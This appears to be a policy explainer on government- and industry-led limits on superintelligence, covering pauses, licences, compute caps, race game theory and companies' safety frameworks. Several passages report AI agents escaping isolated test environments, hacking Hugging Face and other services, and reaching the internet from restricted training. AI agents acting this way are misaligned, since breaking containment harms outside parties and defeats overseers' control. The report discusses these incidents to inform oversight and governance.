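# Government-led and industry-led limits on superintelligence: who can monitor and enforce them

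## What does it take to enforce a limit on superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several frontier developers are trying. Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of such companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their premise was that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. If they are right, a limit needs someone to enforce it. That could be a company, an industry body, courts and insurers, a government, or several governments together. These candidates differ greatly in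 what they can find out and what they can do about it.

The signatories had in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do further research. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's own model, Claude, had written more than 80% of its production code. Anthropic thought the most likely outcome was that AI would automate much of the work while humans kept choosing research directions and judging results, but it considered full recursive self-improvement plausible. By September its chief executive was more alarmed. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

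People who want limits mostly fear a loss of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, before superintelligence arrives. It also argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

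Opponents dispute the danger, the remedy or both. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, rejects the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. A slowdown would also be expensive. It would mean giving up medicines and economic growth, and roughly 40% of the stock market depends on AI, by Axios's figure. American developers and officials also fear that it would hand the lead to China. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, accept that their own plan for a halt would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, and would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is worse.

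### The kinds of limit

A limit is a rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on the training, internal use or release of an AI system. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, calls the ability to restrain AI development "capability restraint". He distinguishes it from safety progress, which is getting better at building a given level of capability safely, and from risk evaluation, which is tracking how dangerous a development is. A company can be good at measuring a danger without having any way to stop development in response.

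Current proposals fall into five types: a promise to pause, a test before release, a licence, a cap on computing power and a ban.

A company that promises to pause commits to stopping when a model reaches a dangerous capability or another condition is met. Some promises are firmer than others. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, if systems existed for checking compliance worldwide, it would "expect" to slow down or pause, provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic was predicting what it would do under a condition nobody can yet meet. It also wrote that the terms of a pause have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which is a useful standard for judging any pause.

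In a pre-release test, an outside or public body examines a model before customers can use it. The Trump administration created a voluntary version by executive order in June 2026, under which a developer may give federal agencies confidential access to a sufficiently capable model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Pre-release testing does not address harm that starts in the laboratory, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during an internal evaluation.

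If a tester can refuse approval, the test works much like a licence, because the developer may not proceed until an authority agrees. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, bases its proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, would have to undergo third-party testing for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a release. A stricter licence would apply before training begins.

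A compute cap limits the amount of computation used to train a model. Scher and colleagues measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the cap is below what developers had already done by 2025. An authority can apply the cap before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. But better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of computation, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well. It is much less clear how inspectors would track new ideas than how they would count chips in a building.

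The ban has the widest public support. On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the non-profit Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. The one-sentence statement does not say who would certify that either condition had been met. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it for the institute as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all of them. No inspector can measure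 either property in a system that does not exist yet, so a ban has to rely on a proxy from the milder limits, such as a compute threshold or a test result, and can work only as well as that proxy does.

### Monitoring, verification, enforcement, commitment

Monitoring means finding out what a developer is doing through reports, tests, audits, inspection or technical measurement. Verification is monitoring good enough to convince a party that does not trust the party being inspected. Both have a long history in arms control. *Verification and implementation*, a teaching text on the subject, covers satellites and seismic sensors, scheduled routine inspections, and unscheduled "challenge" inspections when someone suspects cheating.

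Anthropic also distinguishes detectability from verifiability, with detectability as the lower standard. An analyst can detect an undeclared data centre by spotting it in a satellite image. Verifying a pause is far harder because inspectors must satisfy a suspicious rival that no forbidden training run is happening anywhere.

Neither monitoring nor verification includes acting on a breach. Arms controllers use a separate term, compliance resolution, for settling suspected violations, as in the title of Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019). Enforcement is the coercive part of that process: someone penalizes a breach, or physically or legally prevents it. The first step of Amodei's September plan, to which he committed Anthropic, provides for checking without enforcement. It gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access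 so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors report to an agency that can punish the bank, while evaluators invited in by a company can only report what they find.

A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect its maker to keep even when breaking it would benefit the maker. A promise is usually credible because someone else can punish the maker for breaking it. Sincerity is not enough, since a chief executive who makes a sincere promise may later lose the job, and a legislature may repeal next year what it passed this year.

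### When a breach pays

Economists have a simple account of how costly is costly enough. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) starts from the observation that nobody can take obedience to law for granted, and treats an offence as a choice that the offender weighs against its expected cost. For a developer facing a limit, the threat of punishment deters a breach when

q × F > G

where q is the chance that someone catches and punishes the breach, F is the loss the punishment imposes, and G is what the developer gains by the breach.

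Suppose a law requires three months of testing before release, and a developer would earn an extra $2 billion by skipping it. The penalty is $5 billion. The authority notices 60% of such breaches and punishes half of those, so the probability of punishment, q, is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the expected penalty is $1.5 billion. On average, the developer gains $500 million by breaking the law. Lawmakers could remove that gain by raising the penalty above about $6.7 billion. Or they could keep the penalty at $5 billion and make it more likely that a detected breach is punished. If the authority punishes 70% of the breaches it notices, q rises to 0.42 and the expected penalty rises to $2.1 billion, which is more than the developer would earn by skipping the testing.

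*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) runs a similar calculation, with illustrative figures in Indian rupees, for a company that must safeguard personal data. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year. A breach exposes the company to a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, so a 2.9% chance of incurring the penalty is enough to make compliance the better choice. Since the fine is already large enough, compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect violations. If the regulator is under-resourced, companies will not comply even with a well-drafted statute.

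Frontier AI is probably a harder case, because G may be enormous. Anthropic observes that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. If G is larger than F, no amount of monitoring will deter the breach, since q cannot exceed 1. Lawmakers can raise F only so far, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the breach leads to the kind of catastrophe Scher and colleagues describe, there may also be nobody left to impose the penalty. For the gravest breaches, enforcement must therefore either prevent them, by stopping the training run or withholding the chips, or reduce G by taking away what the developer gained.

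The model also assumes that developers estimate q correctly and care about money, but some care about other things. A founder who believes that a rival would build superintelligence less carefully will put a very high value on building it first, and may be willing to pay the fine.

### Five tests of an enforcer

The inequality yields two tests for any would-be enforcer, sight and punishment. The structure of the AI industry adds three more.

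- Can it see a breach? Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that the data centres behind advanced AI draw power on the scale of small cities and show up in satellite images. Anthropic thinks training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Both can be right: the building is conspicuous, and what the chips inside it are computing is not.

- Can it punish one? The enforcer needs a penalty larger than the gain, or the power to prevent the breach, and it needs the will to use what it has. A penalty that everyone expects the authority to waive adds nothing to the left side of the inequality.

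- Can it reach every developer that matters? Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls China perhaps the greatest single barrier to a pause and notes that Anthropic's June paper never mentions it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, stretch the problem further, because no one can recall them.

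- Can it act independently of those it checks? Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* puts the difficulty as a mismatch: the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and the reverse. Companies are the plain example. Governments are not exempt either, since one that cripples a leading developer also hurts the savings of its own voters. When a regulator's decisions bend toward the interests of the industry it regulates, the usual name is regulatory capture.

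- Can it keep the rule in force over years? Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Politics is one threat to that, and technology is another: Miotti expects that within a few years better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could put the necessary computing beyond anyone's ability to monitor.

Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. If an evaluator can detect every violation but has no power to punish, the penalty F is zero. If a government can impose severe penalties but has no inspectors, the chance of detection q is zero.

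### Who wants what

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, an early call for coordination, already presented a choice between state and industry. It proposed either a project set up by major governments or a collective agreement. Opinions have since come to range from state-led to industry-led approaches.

One camp wants governments to impose the limits. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Scher and colleagues want governments to prohibit superintelligence and verify the prohibition internationally. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* answers the objection in its title by arguing that states have banned dangerous technologies before, including chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. The 1,200 employees are at the cautious end of this camp because they asked for the means to slow down but took no position on using them now. Nate Soares of the Machine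 Intelligence Research Institute called this "softpedaling" in a critique reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

A second camp trusts companies and markets. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open models give defenders more tools, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. The Internet Governance Project argues that no coalition could impose a pause on a sufficiently large and powerful government, and that a pause that did work would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

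The third camp wants a mixture. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding rules. Amodei would let either a government agency or private evaluators do the testing, if the government authorises and inspects the private ones. Under his proposal, only the government could block a model, and only for his four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

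## Why can one company not slow down alone?

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter assumed that competition stops any one company from slowing down. That can sound like an excuse, since they help set the pace. A simple two-player game shows when competition is a valid reason for not slowing down alone.

### Two developers, two choices

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, each choose once between holding back and racing, and neither knows what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, in arbitrary units. If one races alone, it takes the lead and gets 4, while its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

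| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A also does better by racing (1 instead of 0). Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does (a dominant strategy), and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the labs' position in July. Better information would not help, because A would still race even with perfect proof that B was holding back.

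A penalty does help. Suppose an authority punishes racing, and the expected penalty is 1.5. A developer that races alone now gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by holding back, and one that races against a racer gets −0.5 instead of 0. Each developer therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both get 3 and neither is penalized. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect, because a developer never gains more than 1 by racing.

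One reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation is that a rule binding both developers raises its payoff from 1 to 3. Binding only itself would leave it worse off. If the penalty applies to A alone, A holds back while B races, and A's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same logic to rival economies. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any safety work that slows capability makes the country less secure if the rival keeps racing. But the formula leaves out disasters that hurt the winner too, and including them can change each country's incentives.

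### When winning is dangerous too

The lone racer's payoff might be 2 instead of 4, because a developer that wins by skimping on precautions may lose control of what it has built. A would then prefer to hold back if B does (3 instead of 2), but would still prefer to race if B races (1 instead of 0). Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and both developers prefer the first. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, in which the developers race only if they distrust each other.

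Holding back is the better choice for each developer if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too. If A believes that B will hold back with probability p, A gets 3p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half. An inspector who could give both developers that confidence would be enough, without any fines. If an unsafe win were worth only 1, the necessary confidence would fall to one third. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this argument about states. A race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone in it that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

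The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ in a single number, which depends on how dangerous the players think an unsafe win would be. Influential people disagree about that danger. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma reasons. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, which is closer to how a player in an assurance game reasons.

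Developers can fear the outcome of the race and still race. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic continues to build more capable models. In an assurance game, a developer keeps building such models as long as it expects its rivals to race.

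Developers may also disagree about the danger, and one who thinks it is small can restart the race for everyone. If the payoff for racing alone is 2 for A and 4 for B, B races whatever A does, and A races too because it expects B to. The case for state enforcement therefore depends partly on whether all the developers fear an unsafe win. If they do, a trusted inspector may be enough, and a private body could in principle supply one. If even one does not, someone has to be able to punish or stop that developer, even if it has refused to join any voluntary scheme.

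Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the single choice with a continuing one. In their model, two profit-seeking firms set their speed at every moment, from a full stop to flat out, while safety advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms run the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The result depends on the size of that risk:

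- At low risk, both firms race.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from the pattern alone. This resembles the assurance game.
- At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not, even without a government.

Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A real disaster would also hurt people who own no part of either company, so at some levels of risk the firms would race when the public would want them to stop. A government could have good reason to intervene in those cases even if the firms understood the danger perfectly.

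### More racers, and what they know of each other

More than two companies are developing frontier AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe. So a team with capability 1.5 and precautions 0.9 scores 0.6 and loses to a team with capability 1 and precautions 0.2, which scores 0.8. The winner then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

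The teams also have a level of enmity, which measures how much they mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table below uses the paper's formulas to give the probability of disaster for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
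|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race much more dangerous in every column. However, extra teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. With five teams that know no team's capability, halving the enmity between them cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce both their number and their hostility. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

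When every team knows where it stands, the leader will take precautions equal only to its lead divided by the level of enmity. If it took more, the second team could gain by taking fewer than the leader. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's precautions are 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to what they learn, which weakens its apparent case against monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and secrecy makes cheating more attractive because a firm that hides its internal capabilities until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Real developers revise their plans constantly, so the second model is the better guide to monitoring. The first still gives a reason not to publish a close ranking of rivals who have no agreement to slow down.

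### What the developers asked for in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did, which is the right policy in an assurance game. It added that one lab could pause immediately, but this would mainly change who was in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify each other's compliance, but noted that such regimes took decades to build.

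Four days later, OpenAI called for an international organization that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals and said they expected AI systems to do a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. In either game, a company that expects its rivals to race would call for a way to slow development while planning to speed up its own.

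The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July and asked the US government to back international work on methods to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say what the methods should be or who should decide to use them. Nolan reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

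A copy of the launch list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, conspicuously missing.

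An employee's signature does not commit the employer. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The companies whose leaders signed "could just stop", as the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky says in the same article, but in either game a developer that stops while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.

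By September, OpenAI wanted national law as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory federal safety rules based on a model's capabilities that would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He also wanted governments to agree on shared safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop. In the meantime, OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards. Pachocki wrote that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce such safety bars. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out a few days after Lehane's, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of them, as Mowshowitz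 (2026) summarised it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

These appeals do not reveal how dangerous developers think an unsafe win would be, because in both games a developer gains from a rule that binds everyone. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and critics suspect large labs of wanting rules that keep smaller competitors out. Axios reported that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores also accused OpenAI of working against mandatory audits in several states.

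In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together to restrain themselves. They wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Within the same week, OpenAI was urging Congress to make rules.

### Could restraint hold without an enforcer?

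A developer that is well ahead could use its lead to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Pachocki says the company will withhold further scaling on its own as needed. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. One company can therefore slow itself, at least for a time, but it can hold back the whole frontier only until the next developer catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take China about six months. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader also stops only until safety or its rival has caught up.

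The AI researcher Jeremy Howard offered a cleverer version of restraint by one company in June 2026, which Willison (2026) quoted. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. He does not favour slowing down, and was criticising Anthropic, which he accused of reserving its best model for frontier research. Under his proposal, the frontier would stay still only until a competitor, helped by the leader's own model, overtook the leader. That competitor would then have to stop in turn. The proposal would therefore have to bind every future leader, and somebody would have to enforce it on a leader that refused.

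Customers might also reward caution. In the first game, a premium of more than 1 for the developer that holds back would work as well as a penalty of more than 1 for the one that races. Lehane argues that technical superiority will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it. Anthropic built its strategy on a similar hope, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". It would show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and so get AI companies to compete on safety. The strategy has worked commercially, but Amodei now says that investing in safety is not enough and that capabilities must advance more slowly.

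One company cannot slow down alone, probably because customers pay for the safety of what they buy. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its data. It has much less reason to pay for precautions during a training run it never sees, against a risk that falls mostly on other people. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and one of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

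Repetition gives more ground for hope. Suppose the two developers play the original prisoner's dilemma over and over, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff compared with this one's. A developer that keeps the bargain gets 3 in every round. A cheat gets 4 once and 1 in each round after that. Keeping the bargain pays when

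3 / (1 − w) ≥ 4 + w / (1 − w)

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/3. Even fairly impatient companies could cooperate on those terms, with no authority to punish them.

They also need to catch cheating quickly, however. If a cheat can race in secret for three rounds, it collects 4 three times before the retaliation begins, and w has to be at least 0.69. They also need to expect further rounds. A developer who believes that one more push will bring recursive self-improvement and a permanent lead has little reason to fear later retaliation. Its w is close to zero, so the bargain fails just when the danger is greatest. Any open agreement among competitors to slow down would also have to comply with antitrust law, a difficulty that one OpenAI signatory of the July letter raised.

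People behave somewhat as this theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took account of their opponent's last move, which any agreement enforced by retaliation depends on. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in an idealised game may not behave as companies do, but Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result by a different method. In their pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races. This is a serious weakness for any private agreement to slow down, because an industry with several frontier developers will nearly always have one that is behind.

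## Have companies kept the limits they set themselves?

Frontier developers set limits for themselves well before they asked governments for any. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. These documents, known as frontier safety frameworks, list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks, but the companies still write them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software to the promises of frontier laboratories. Rost considers those promises the weakest institutional design of the six, and also the mechanism actually in use for the most capable systems.

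Companies have kept some of their limits even when doing so hurt their business. They have also often rewritten their limits, and in most cases the company alone decided whether a limit applied.

### How a framework works

Companies' safety policies usually include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards are ready, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by the non-profit evaluator METR. There are several steps between a worrying model and a halt, and the company has discretion at each.

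OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

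One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI research, and a model reaches it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. After readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance, not the productivity of researchers. Doubling the rate of progress is probably much harder, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

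The company then tests the model, but the results may be unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In August, OpenAI's tests and outside experts could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, was Critical. OpenAI tightened its controls before it knew whether Astra was.

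A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. When OpenAI's models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, the company expanded its testing and added security controls. For the more severe Critical level, OpenAI had committed to pausing development while it worked out further measures, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

The companies themselves decide whether their safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who may reject its advice. Anthropic gives outsiders a larger role in reviewing its decisions. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, has had the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's employees can also report suspected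 breaches of the policy, and a written rule protects them from retaliation.

Companies can also change the frameworks they write. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the ninth version in less than three years. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties. It includes a procedure for approving changes.

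Rost uses a test of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. It requires that others can observe an organisation's conduct, and that a competent body can demand a justification and impose consequences. Published frameworks and risk reports help make conduct observable, and outside reviewers can ask for justifications, but a voluntary framework gives nobody outside the company the power to impose consequences.

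### What the companies took back

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the most important promise in Anthropic's original policy, which was to pause developing and deploying models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes a roadmap of detailed safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. The current policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

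In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it, though any company can do that. Under the old policy, outsiders could point to a missing safeguard and ask why Anthropic had not stopped, but now they can mostly just argue about the quality of its reports.

The withdrawal is easy to defend as strategy, for the reason Anthropic gave in June against pausing alone, but it damages the case for self-imposed limits. Anthropic has a reputation for caution and had publicly maintained the promise for more than two years, yet it dropped it before anyone had made it pause.

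*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that, under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause can have a legitimate purpose, since the threat of retaliation can deter a single rival from dropping its safeguards. But if six developers each had such a clause, one careless release would allow the other five to loosen their rules. OpenAI also decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

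The same revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version more sensibly structured and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

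Anthropic has also broken its own rules in small ways, and it published the list. Reviewing the first year of its policy in October 2024, the company found four shortfalls:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tasks in its test of model autonomy, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the policy as well.
- It left out some basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do.
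- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months, to avoid rushed work, and amended the policy to note that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. A regulator might well have agreed to both changes, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to make them.

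Outside graders have less information than the company did. Rost asks the same six questions of every arrangement, gives one of four grades from "strong" to "failing", and relies on public documents. He warns that the grades are one analyst's judgment. He also cannot tell whether arrangements for the most capable systems get lower grades because of what the systems can do or because the people who designed the arrangements chose weak rules. Graders can use this method to compare what companies have written and disclosed, but they could not have used it to find out what OpenAI's agents were doing in June 2026.

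### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Forlini reported that they also hacked four other services.

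OpenAI had missed a warning. By its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team inside the company saw signs of the behaviour in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about these signs, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July.

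OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had reserved close monitoring for the work it considered riskiest. A developer has better access to its own machines than any inspector is likely to get, but this makes it the best monitor only if it monitors them and if people who notice something can report it to the people who make decisions.

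OpenAI published a detailed account of its failure within six weeks, without law enforcement having to force it to. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

### Two pauses and a delayed release

OpenAI had already withdrawn its staff's access to one model earlier in the year. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model could work alone for very long periods and misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. The pauses that followed the Hugging Face incident were much larger.

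| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | A research agent reached the internet from a restricted training environment |
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run; many Astra and cybersecurity jobs | Training, evaluation and tool use by the latest models |
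| **What continued** | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers |
| **Length** | Two weeks for models meant for release; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |

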